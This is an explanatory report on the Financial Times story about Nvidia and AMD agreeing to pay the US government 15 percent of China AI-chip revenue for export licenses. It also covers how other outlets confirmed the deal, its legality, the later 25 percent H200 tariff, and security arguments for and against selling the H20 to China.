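# Demetri Sevastopulo's Reporting on Nvidia's China Chip Sales and the 15 Percent Deal

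## What did Sevastopulo report, and was it confirmed?

On August 10, 2025, Demetri Sevastopulo of the Financial Times reported that the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. In exchange, they would receive the export licenses they needed to sell those chips there. The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Unnamed officials confirmed the outline to other news organizations almost immediately, and President Donald Trump confirmed it publicly on August 11.

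Sevastopulo is the newspaper's US-China correspondent in Washington. According to *Demetri Sevastopulo*, a university biography from the 21st Century China Center, he has also been the paper's Washington bureau chief and its Pentagon and CIA correspondent, and in an earlier career he traded currency derivatives for Citibank in Tokyo.

His story came at the end of two weeks in which the Financial Times published several reports on US technology controls and the trade talks with China. Reuters and the other outlets that relayed those reports credited the newspaper without naming a reporter. Other Financial Times journalists also cover chips and China, so this report attributes the surrounding stories to the newspaper rather than to Sevastopulo.

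### Export licenses and chips built for China

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. For AI chips, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants these licenses. When BIS requires a license for a product, the company must apply before selling it, and BIS can approve the application, refuse it or leave it unanswered. If BIS issues no licenses, the requirement works as a ban, which officials can later relax by granting licenses, without changing any rule. Much of what happened to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 happened this way.

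In 2022, the United States began restricting which chips Nvidia could sell to China, out of fear that they would help China's AI industry and military. It tightened the limits in late 2023. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode about the H20, that when the government sets a limit, companies design new chips that fall just under it. City AM's *Nvidia and AMD to pay US 15 per cent cut on China* explains that Nvidia developed the H20 and AMD developed the MI308 for Chinese customers after the 2023 rules barred more advanced hardware.

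Nvidia cut the H20's raw computing power to get it under the limits. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the result as a poor chip for training large AI models, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. But Nvidia also gave the H20 strong memory, which made it very good at inference, the stage when a finished model does its work for users.

Chinese companies wanted the H20. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of the chips to China in 2024. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, cited a report in The Information that leading Chinese technology firms bought another $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, stockpiling ahead of the controls they expected. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry at Tufts University, told NPR that the H20 was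 better than many, perhaps most, Chinese-made chips, and that China could not make enough of its own.

### The April block and the summer reversal

Two opposite accounts of the administration's first moves on the H20 carry the same date. On April 9, 2025, Feng and Allyn reported that the White House had put planned curbs on the chip on hold. Their two sources said the change came after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. One of them said it followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in American data centers. But Rhodium Group gives April 9 as the date of the letter in which the administration restricted the H20 and chips of equivalent performance. This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a license requirement on one company without first publishing a general rule. No general rule had followed by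 July, when Rhodium's analysts wrote.

Nvidia disclosed the restriction in a securities filing the next week and said it would take a $5.5 billion charge as a result. Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, reported on April 16 that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and that shares in both companies had dropped about 7 percent in after-hours trading. The Associated Press later dated the $5.5 billion estimate to July, but it comes from the April filing.

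Huang kept lobbying, meeting Trump at the White House on July 10 before leaving for China. On July 14, Nvidia said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, and that the company hoped to begin deliveries soon. AMD made a similar statement about its MI308 chip.

Officials gave more than one reason for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to negotiations over rare earths, metals used in high-performance magnets, whose export China had restricted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no trade of chips for rare earths, and Rhodium's analysts pointed out the contradiction. Lutnick also argued that it was better for American interests if Chinese developers kept building with American technology, and played down the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth-best chip". That reasoning would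 support the sale even without a concession from Beijing.

The Financial Times reported on August 10 that Trump changed his mind about the restrictions in June, and City AM and Capital Brief gave the same month when they summarized the deal. June appears to be a mistake, because the paper's earlier coverage points to July. On July 28, the Financial Times reported that the restrictions ended three months after the administration imposed them in April. Its August 8 story, as relayed by the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, said Nvidia was frustrated that licenses had still not come three weeks after Trump's decision, which would put the decision in mid-July. The same story linked the decision to Huang's personal appeal at the White House, which fits his visit on July 10. Trump could have decided in June and kept it to himself for a few weeks, but none of these accounts suggests that he did.

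### Orders to BIS during the trade talks

On July 28 the Financial Times reported that the United States had paused new curbs on technology exports to China. BIS had been told in recent months to avoid tough moves against China, in order to keep the trade talks on course and help Trump secure a meeting with President Xi Jinping later in the year. American and Chinese officials began a round of those talks in Stockholm the same day.

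The report relied on a broad set of anonymous sources. Engadget's *Trump temporarily drops export controls to smooth negotiations with China* counts eight people, including current and former US officials. The Asia Business Daily's *Trump Orders Halt to China Export Controls to Facilitate Trade Deal* describes all eight as current or former officials, a small difference that probably comes from condensing the original. The Financial Times also learned in advance of a letter to Lutnick in which 20 security experts and former officials objected to the H20 sales.

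The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* records that Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered questions Reuters sent outside business hours. Rhodium Group's analysts provided some circumstantial support. They listed several measures that BIS had drafted but not issued, including one that would have extended the US trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted company, and judged that the trade war had discouraged this tougher approach. An instruction to hold back could explain the unissued rules, but so could a staff shortage at BIS, which Feng and Allyn had found in April was already slowing the H20 controls. The claim that BIS received such an instruction therefore rests on the newspaper's eight sources.

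### The first H20 licenses

In July, Nvidia had been promised licenses but had not received any. Huang met Trump again on Wednesday, August 6, and on Friday, August 8, the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department had begun issuing licenses for the H20. heise online's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China* attributes the confirmation in the Financial Times story to a BIS spokesperson.

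Reuters reported the same news that day, citing a US official for the licenses and two other sources for the Wednesday meeting. Its story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China*, said the Financial Times had reported it first. Reuters could not establish how many licenses BIS had issued, which Chinese companies could buy the chips, or the value of the chips the licenses covered. Nvidia, which had warned that the curbs would cut its sales by $8 billion in the July quarter alone, declined to comment.

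On that Friday, nobody had yet reported that Nvidia would have to pay for the licenses. It looked as if its chief executive had gotten a slow bureaucracy to act by visiting the president.

### The 15 percent report and its sources

Two days later, Sevastopulo's story reported the 15 percent price. Different claims in the story came from different people, and we can tell from other outlets' summaries which claims came from whom.

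A US official said Nvidia would share 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China and AMD would share the same percentage of its MI308 revenue, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale income to US*. Capital Brief describes the sources as unnamed people, including this official, and says the companies accepted the payment as a condition for the previous week's licenses. People familiar with the arrangement also said the administration had not yet decided how to use the money, a detail repeated in HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip*.

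Export-control experts told the newspaper that no US company had before agreed to give up part of its revenue to obtain an export license.

Nvidia replied to the Financial Times and sent other outlets a similar statement, which said, "We follow rules the US government sets for our participation in worldwide markets." The company added that it had not shipped H20s to China for months and hoped that the rules would let American companies compete there. It neither confirmed nor denied the deal. AMD did not respond to the outlets that followed up on the story.

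A share of revenue is a heavier charge than the same share of profit because the seller owes it before subtracting manufacturing and other costs. If Nvidia had sold as many H20s a year under the deal as analysts thought it sold in 2024, the government would have received $1.8 billion a year from Nvidia, plus AMD's payments.

### How others confirmed it

Bloomberg first relayed the story, then confirmed it. The Bloomberg version in the South China Morning Post attributes the terms to the Financial Times and the official it cited. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, reported identical terms for Bloomberg on Sunday evening, citing a person familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity to discuss internal deliberations.

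Freifeld's Reuters article *US to take cut of Nvidia, AMD chip sales to China* reported that a US official had confirmed the 15 percent payment and that the administration did not believe sales of the H20 and similar chips compromised national security. The official did not know when or exactly how the agreement would take effect, and said only that the administration would comply with the law.

An official also confirmed the revenue-sharing terms to the Associated Press, according to The Independent's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue to U.S*. The official, who insisted on anonymity because the government had not formally announced the policy, said the "broad strokes" of the Financial Times report were accurate, which is a little looser than confirming every detail. DW, the German broadcaster, cited The New York Times, Bloomberg and the Financial Times for the account that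 Huang had agreed to the payment when he met Trump at the White House.

It is hard to say how much these confirmations strengthen one another, because each outlet kept its source anonymous and the same official could have spoken to several reporters over one weekend. Each outlet did separately establish that someone inside the government was willing to confirm the story.

Trump confirmed at a press conference on Monday, August 11, that the two companies would share 15 percent of their revenue from the China sales. He said he had wanted 20 percent in exchange for the licenses, but Huang talked him down. "So we negotiated a little deal," he said, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). If H20 sales had stayed at their 2024 level, the five-point reduction would have saved Nvidia $600 million a year. Trump justified allowing the H20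 sales by calling the chip "obsolete". Asked about a reduced version of a much newer Nvidia chip, the B300, he said he expected Huang to come back to see him about it, The Wire China (2025) reported.

Trump's account is stronger evidence than any of the anonymous ones because he was a party to the deal and spoke on the record. It establishes that there was an agreement, what the percentage was and that the government granted the licenses in return. Nvidia declined to discuss the details that day, and AMD had not replied to the Associated Press. Trump's confirmation left open whether the government could lawfully take the money and whether the companies would ever pay any.

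### Beijing's request on memory chips

On the same Sunday as the 15 percent story, the Financial Times reported that China wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of the trade talks. Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing hoped this would happen before a possible summit between Trump and Xi. HBM is fast memory that sits in stacks beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data. The newspaper said China was concerned because chip designers such as Huawei cannot produce competitive AI chips in quantity without enough HBM, however good their processors are.

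The evidence for this report was thinner than for the 15 percent deal. Shah relayed it for Reuters in *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*, attributing it only to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and got no response from the White House, the State Department or China's foreign ministry. If the experts who heard the request were among the newspaper's sources, the account would be close to first-hand. One insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC", China's leading chip manufacturer. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) repeated the remark.

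The request helps explain why China received the H20 coolly. A government that wants its own companies to make AI chips has more use for the memory that goes into them than for a finished American product. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden way to get around its security. Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors. On August 10, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV called the chip unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and noted that consumers could choose not to buy it. A 15 percent share of H20 sales would be worth nothing if Chinese customers didn't buy the chip.

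### Reporting and opinion

No podcast or column has been found in which Sevastopulo gives his own opinion of the 15 percent deal. He describes his Substack, Asia Lens, as a place for his photography, event notices and links to his Financial Times stories, without their text because the newspaper charges for it.

The strong language around the story came from people other than Sevastopulo, and some of it appeared in outlets other than the Financial Times. Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the arrangement "wild" in Freifeld's story for Reuters. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told the Associated Press that a 15 percent cut of sales was a tax, whatever the government called it. In the Financial Times's July 28 story, a former official said that Trump had given up the H20 and received nothing for it.

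## Could the government lawfully take a share of the sales, and was it paid?

Several lawyers and former officials said the 15 percent deal was unlawful soon after Sevastopulo's story. No court appears to have ruled on it, partly because the two companies best placed to sue had reportedly agreed to the terms. Nvidia's top lawyer has since said under oath that the company never paid. In January 2026, the administration imposed a charge on sales of a more powerful chip in the form of an import tariff.

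### The Export Clause

The Export Clause in Article I, section 9 of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any ..." The 15 percent deal violates the clause only if the payment counts as a tax, the tax falls on exports, and the exports leave from a state. If all three conditions are met, even an act of Congress could not make the deal lawful, because the clause binds Congress too, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains.

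Calling the payment a fee would not make it lawful. The Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters a user fee, a "charge designed as compensation for Government-supplied services, facilities, or benefits", but it applies that exception strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), a shoe exporter challenged a harbor maintenance tax of 0.125 percent of the value of its cargo. The government defended the tax as a fee for using the ports. The Court unanimously rejected that defense because the value of cargo does not reliably indicate how much its owner uses a harbor.

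A share of chip revenue has the same defect. Under the deal, Nvidia would have owed $150,000 on $1 million of H20 sales and $150 million on $1 billion, though BIS might do much the same work on both applications. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he did not see what the charge could be except a tax. A docking fee at a government port would be different because the shipper gets to use the dock in return.

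The Court has also applied the clause to taxes on things closely tied to exported goods. *United States v. IBM* (1996) concerned a federal tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM sought a refund of the tax on insurance for its export shipments. The tax did not single out exports, but IBM won because an older decision had treated a tax on insuring an export shipment as a tax on the export itself. Revenue from selling a chip is surely more closely tied to the chip than insurance on its shipment is. *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise expected courts to reject the argument that a charge on revenue is not a charge on exports.

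The government could cite an older decision, *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), in which the Court allowed an ordinary income tax on a company that mostly exported. The trade policy researcher Clark Packard suggested that the deal might survive on the same ground. Ilya Somin, a law professor who was suing the administration over its tariffs, replied in an article carried by the Cato Institute that the decision protects only general taxes, which treat export income like any other income. The 15 percent deal covered two companies' sales of particular chips to one country.

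The weak point in the case against the deal is that there is a real chance the Export Clause never applied to the H20. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the chip in Taiwan, and CSIS pointed out that a chip shipped from there does not leave from an American state. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, sides with the deal's opponents but concedes that some decisions limit the clause to goods leaving American soil. The Supreme Court has never directly decided the question.

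### The ban on license fees

The statutory argument applies regardless of where the chips come from. BIS issues licenses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose section 4815(c) forbids any fee "in connection with" filing, processing or considering a license application.

A defender of the deal could say that Nvidia would owe the 15 percent on its sales, and that applying for a license was still free. But "in connection with" is a broad phrase, and by Trump's own account at a press conference, the payment was the price of the licenses. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban, so a ruling is hard to predict. For the H20, the argument based on the ban still looks like the stronger of the two, because it requires only a link between the payment and the license.

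Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, considered the deal illegal on both grounds, according to Vox's Future Perfect newsletter. Reason (2025) quoted a former export control official who saw "bribery or blackmail, or both", but conceded that such deals might technically survive legal scrutiny.

Dong, a former litigator who works for a legal advocacy group, also makes a separation-of-powers argument. Only Congress can levy taxes, and the Supreme Court has interpreted a general law on agency fees to let agencies recover the cost of specific services, but not to raise revenue. Trump said that if he was going to grant the licenses, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something". Dong takes the remark as evidence that the deal was meant to raise revenue.

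### Does it matter that the companies agreed?

Defenders of the deal can reply that the payment is not a tax, because Nvidia and AMD were free to refuse the terms and stay out of the Chinese market. On this view, the payment is one side of a voluntary bargain that would let each company keep 85 percent of revenue it could not otherwise earn.

Somin answers that an agreement cannot give the executive a taxing power that the Constitution withholds. Otherwise, the government could demand extra taxes in exchange for defending people against a foreign attack, and most would presumably agree to pay. The point about benefit has a similar problem, because Nvidia stood to gain relief from a restriction that the same administration had imposed four months earlier.

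Treasury Secretary Bessent made the deal harder to defend. According to Fortune (2025), he called it a "beta test" that could spread to other industries and argued that these chips raised no national security concerns. If he was right, the government had no security reason to withhold the licenses and used its power to withhold them only as leverage to get the money.

### Who could sue

Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to challenge the payment but little reason to do so, because the government could refuse the licenses if they won. Anyone else would have to show standing, which requires an injury that the challenged action caused and that a court ruling could remedy.

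Dong lists many parties that might have a claim. Chinese chip companies such as Huawei and Cambricon face new competition from licensed American chips. Cloud companies outside China could lose Chinese customers who now rent computing power from them. American AI developers would compete with better-equipped Chinese rivals, and other buyers might wait longer or pay more for scarce chips. Some states might also have a claim, because a payment that reduces Nvidia's net income also reduces the state corporate tax calculated from it.

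Most of these plaintiffs, though, would be harmed by the licenses, not the payment. If a court struck down the payment alone, Nvidia could keep selling and Huawei would be no better off. Dong's theory therefore works only if the administration would refuse licenses once it could no longer charge for them, which Dong infers from Trump's remarks. The states don't have this problem, because the payment itself reduces their tax revenue, but the amounts might be tiny.

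The Congressional Research Service describes one lawsuit, which two Nvidia shareholders filed in Delaware in January 2026 over the later 25 percent charge. They relied on the ban on license fees but asked the court only for access to company records.

### What Nvidia and AMD disclosed

In August 2025, Nvidia told investors it had nothing to pay yet. In a securities filing quoted by Capital Brief, the company said US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent of revenue from licensed H20 sales but had published no regulation to that effect. It warned that any such request might expose it to litigation, raise its costs and benefit competitors with no such arrangement. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, repeated on the earnings call that there was no regulation, according to Fortune (2025). There was also no revenue to share, because Nvidia had not shipped any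 H20s under the licenses that a few Chinese customers had received.

Beijing had a good deal to do with that. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in July, and in August reports spread that the authorities wanted to limit purchases of the H20. Huang seemed surprised when reporters in Taiwan asked him about this. He said the Chinese authorities had asked him to work with the Trump administration on getting the licenses, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA CEO Huang Breaks Silence On Talks With Trump*. If so, either Beijing had changed its mind or its agencies disagreed.

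Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the quarter that ended in October, and MLex's *Nvidia excludes H20 sales to China from forecast amid geopolitical uncertainty* (2025) listed regulatory setbacks in China among the reasons for caution. The company said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips that quarter if geopolitical issues eased, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*. The issues evidently did not ease, and Nvidia later reported H20 sales of roughly $50 million for the quarter, one-fortieth of the low end of that range.

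AMD did better, reporting about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China for the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the revenue came from orders from earlier in the year, which the company shipped once the government approved a license. Sun (2026) also reported that AMD expected only about $100 million more in the first quarter of 2026.

These sales were far from the $23 billion that the research firm Bernstein had estimated for the H20 in China in 2025.

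| Chip sales | Revenue | 15 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| H20, Bernstein's estimate for 2025 | $23 billion | $3.45 billion |
| H20, what Nvidia said it could ship in the quarter to October 2025 | $2 billion to $5 billion | $300 million to $750 million |
| H20, what Nvidia reported for that quarter | about $50 million | about $7.5 million |
| MI308, fourth quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | about $58.5 million |
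| MI308, AMD's forecast for the first quarter of 2026 | about $100 million | about $15 million |

The $7.5 million figure is based on the assumption that all of those H20s went to China under licenses, but Nvidia had sold some of its H20 stock elsewhere earlier in the year.

Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified to congressional investigators on December 2, 2026 that the company had shipped very little and that "we didn't pay any 15 percent". He said the administration had expected the money, and that he had pointed out that Nvidia would not pay because no statute or regulation required it to. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* reports that Teter cited both the ban on license fees and the Constitution, which put him in agreement with the deal's critics.

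This is hard to reconcile with Sevastopulo's report that the companies had agreed to pay, or with Trump's "little deal". The most likely explanation is that Huang accepted the percentage in August 2025 and Nvidia's lawyers then declined to pay until the government put the requirement into law. The August filing fits that sequence, since it describes an "expectation" barely two weeks after Trump announced an agreement.

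It is unclear whether AMD paid. Under the reported terms, the government's share of its sales in the last quarter of 2025 alone would have been $58.5 million. But sales figures do not show whether AMD handed over that share, and Teter spoke only for Nvidia.

### The 25 percent charge

Teter complained that no legal instrument required the payment. In January 2026, the administration created one for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Trump had agreed the month before to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

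On January 14, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods when the Commerce Department finds that those imports threaten national security. The next day, BIS issued a rule on licenses to sell the same chips to China. It had presumed that it would deny them, but now it would consider applications case by case, as long as an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips first. The rule does not mention the 25 percent, but an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States, incur the tariff and pass the test before it can go to China.

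The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, public agencies and most other domestic uses. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the tariff would apply to any chip that stayed in the United States.

heise's *AI Chips for China* describes the security review as a way to open a loophole in the Export Clause, and on paper the design does help the government. The tariff applies to an import. In February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, gave Trump no power to impose tariffs, it observed that Section 232 does authorize duties. Defenders can also point out that a chip made in the United States and sold to China would escape the charge.

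But routing the H200 through the United States deprives the government of its best defense of the 15 percent deal, that the chips are not exported from a state. The H20 could go straight from Taiwan to China, while the H200 leaves for China from American soil, and it is there only because BIS required it. Dong notes that the Supreme Court judges a tax by how it operates in practice, whatever its label. The tariff exempts nearly every chip that stays in the country and applies to the ones that leave, so in practice it works as a tax on exports.

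The scheme is also legally doubtful under the two statutes. Section 232 is meant for adjusting imports, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the administration as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". The ban on license fees could also apply to a fee that the government collects under another law, because it covers any fee "in connection with" an application. The Congressional Research Service leaves these questions open, while Dong considers the scheme plainly illegal. On the Export Clause, Dong has the better argument unless the government can show that importers pay the tariff on some chips that stay in the United States.

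### Huang's account of the percentages

Huang has described under oath how he and Trump arrived at 25 percent. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the interview took place on December 1, 2026, the transcript was released on December 4, and it contains 138 uses of "I do not recall". Huang did recall the percentages. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Trump started at 50 percent, which Huang thought too high, so "I suggested 15 percent", and "when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that".

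Trump's account in August 2025 was about the H20, and it began at 20 percent and ended at 15. The two accounts probably describe different negotiations, in which case they do not conflict. The 25 percent rate is for the H200, and Cameron connects the opening demand for 50 percent to that chip too. Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the same connection, according to *Huang Told Congress Trump Sought a Cut of Nvidia’s China Chip Sales* (Davis, 2026), a newsletter item based on a New Republic article. If the negotiations were separate, Huang was trying to carry the H20 rate over to a better chip.

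It is still unclear which chip each figure refers to. Huang does not name one in his quoted remarks, and neither does the summary in The Information's *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China Chip Sales*. He may have conflated two negotiations, with the 15 percent coming from August 2025 and the 25 percent from December. If so, Trump's 20 percent and Huang's 50 percent would be competing accounts of how the H20 talks began.

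Teter remembered Huang playing a smaller part. He said Trump was "casting around", asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent, and Huang explained how each would affect the business. In both accounts, Trump was setting the rate in conversation with the company that would owe it. That makes the 25 percent charge harder to justify, because the law behind it allows a tariff only in response to a threat from imports.

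## Why did security experts and members of Congress object to the H20 deal?

Some critics thought the United States should not let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, with or without a fee, because the chip would strengthen Chinese AI and the Chinese military. Others thought the government should not sell permission that it had withheld on security grounds. Many people held both views, but someone who thought the H20 was harmless could still object to the fee. The objection to the sale came first, and most of the letters against it date from July 2025, before Sevastopulo reported the 15 percent deal.

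### The letter from 20 experts

On July 28, 2025, Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and 19 others asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to keep blocking the H20. They called the chip "a potent accelerator of China's frontier [most advanced] AI capabilities" in their request, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025).

The signers' first argument was about inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. The newest models need far more of it because they work through a problem at length before answering. The signers wrote that the H20 was better at inference than the H100, an Nvidia chip that the United States already barred from China. They expected the Chinese military to use both the chips and the models running on them, even if civilian companies bought the chips, because Beijing has a policy of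 adapting commercial technology for military use.

They also argued that making H20s for China would leave fewer chips for American developers, since the H20 needs many of the same components and factories as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which were in short supply. That argument doesn't apply to H20s that Nvidia had made before the April block.

Finally, they warned that the reversal might encourage China to ask for more. Beijing did ask for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, though it had reasons to want the memory anyway.

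Half of the signers came mainly from government. They were Pottinger; David Feith and Liza Tobin, both formerly of the National Security Council; Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency; Diana Banks Thompson, Lloyd Thrall and Morgan Plummer, who had worked at or with the Pentagon; the retired admiral Mark Montgomery; and Peter Mattis and Satya Thallam, who had worked for congressional bodies. The other half were Brad Carson, Oren Cass, Michael Brown, Tim Fist, Samuel Hammond, Craig Singleton and Michael Sobolik, from think tanks and advocacy groups; the magazine editor Julius Krein; the consultant James Mulvenon; and the investor Kyle Bass.

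Some officials inside BIS were also uneasy about the decision to allow the sales, rather than about the fee. Sevastopulo's August 10 story, *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenues* (2025), attributes this to people familiar with the situation but gives no names, numbers or reasons.

### More memory, less computing power

Trump called the H20 "obsolete", while the experts thought it beat the H100 at inference. The specifications explain how both descriptions could seem reasonable.

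| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 148 | about 990 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |

The H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that number assumes a technique that skips half of the calculations, so it has to be halved before it can be compared with the H20's.

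The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's computing power but 19 percent more memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. A language model generates its answer in small pieces called tokens, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If those parameters fill 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. That rate is the maximum number of tokens per second for a single user, however fast the processor is.

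The H20's advantage over the H100 shrinks when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can then read the parameters once and use them for everyone, so calculation becomes the bottleneck and the H100 can be faster. Training also involves a lot of calculation for each piece of data, so the H20 is poor at it.

The experts took their claim about inference from *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 Institute for Progress analysis that one of them, Fist, co-wrote. It puts the H20's advantage at 20 percent, a figure from Patel, Nishball and Xie's *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023). They published the figure before the H20 went into mass production, so they probably calculated it from the chip's specifications. The figure is close to the H20's 19 percent advantage in bandwidth and is best read as applying to inference limited by memory.

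Leicht argued in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that a good inference chip mostly does not help anyone build a frontier model. A country that could import only H20s could run models it already had, but would lack the hardware to develop a competitive one. Leicht also thought that banning the chip would change the message of American policy, from stopping China's frontier development to holding back its AI more generally.

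The Institute for Progress replied to this kind of argument by pointing out that developers now use inference to build models. They use existing models to generate training data, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. The H20 is well suited to generating those attempts. Chinese companies also had other chips for the rest of the work, including Nvidia H800s bought before the 2023 rules, so Leicht's example of a country with only H20s does not quite match China's situation.

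The evidence that Chinese companies trained large models on H20s is weaker. American rules forbid supplying such chips for a Chinese "supercomputer", a system with 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) of 32-bit computing power in a limited space. The institute calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that threshold, and that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model with fewer. It concluded that Tencent had probably built a system above the threshold.

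But John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), put the same threshold at about 4,550 chips in a July 18 letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The two numbers differ because Nvidia lists two speeds for 32-bit work, 74 and 44 trillion operations per second. With 4,550 chips, Tencent could have finished in roughly two and a half to five and a half months, which makes a violation less certain. Tencent's instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training.

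### The case for selling

Nvidia called the critics' claims "misguided" and inconsistent with the administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025) reported that the company's spokesperson said the H20 would not improve anyone's military capabilities and would help America win over developers worldwide. Five Senate Democrats said on July 28 that the sales contradicted the same plan, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025). Both sides can cite the plan because it calls for American technological leadership and for keeping adversaries from turning American innovations against the country.

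Lutnick made the commercial argument most bluntly, saying he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. A developer who has written code for Nvidia's chips has to rework it to switch to Huawei's. DW noted that Huang had called the export controls a failure because they pushed Chinese firms toward local technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also argued that selling would deny revenue to Huawei. Nvidia compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, where in its view America had lost its leadership.

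Lutnick and Moolenaar had similar standards for chip sales to China but disagreed about how far the H20 exceeded Chinese chips. Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead" of what China could build, and Moolenaar proposed a limit slightly above the current capability of Chinese chips. Moolenaar thought the H20 far surpassed anything China could make in quantity, and cited an official estimate that Huawei would produce about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Bernstein had expected Nvidia to sell 1.5 million H20s in China that year, more than seven times as many.

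Bessent claimed in July that Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip. If so, the security risk would be smaller, but it would also be less clear why Chinese developers would become addicted to Nvidia's chips.

If Huawei can make more chips than it sells, an H20 sale may replace a sale by Huawei. If Huawei already sells everything it makes, an H20 adds to China's total computing power and takes little revenue from Huawei, except perhaps by lowering the prices it can charge. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis that argues for keeping the controls, McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce less than 3 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, or about 5 percent if its assumed output were doubled. If these estimates are roughly right, Huawei's output would have to be many times larger before H20s mainly displaced Chinese chips.

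The claim about addiction needs different evidence, namely how many Chinese developers moved their software to Huawei's chips during the April block and whether they moved back when they could buy H20s again. The second point is hard to test because so few H20s reached China. On military use, procurement records that name the H20, or models running on it, would be stronger evidence than the general policy of military-civil fusion.

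It is unclear why Beijing discouraged H20 purchases. Bessent thought it showed that China was worried about Nvidia's chips, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). McGuire thought it was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones. In January 2026, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) described China as reportedly ready to buy the H200 for commercial use, unlike the H20. That fits McGuire's explanation better.

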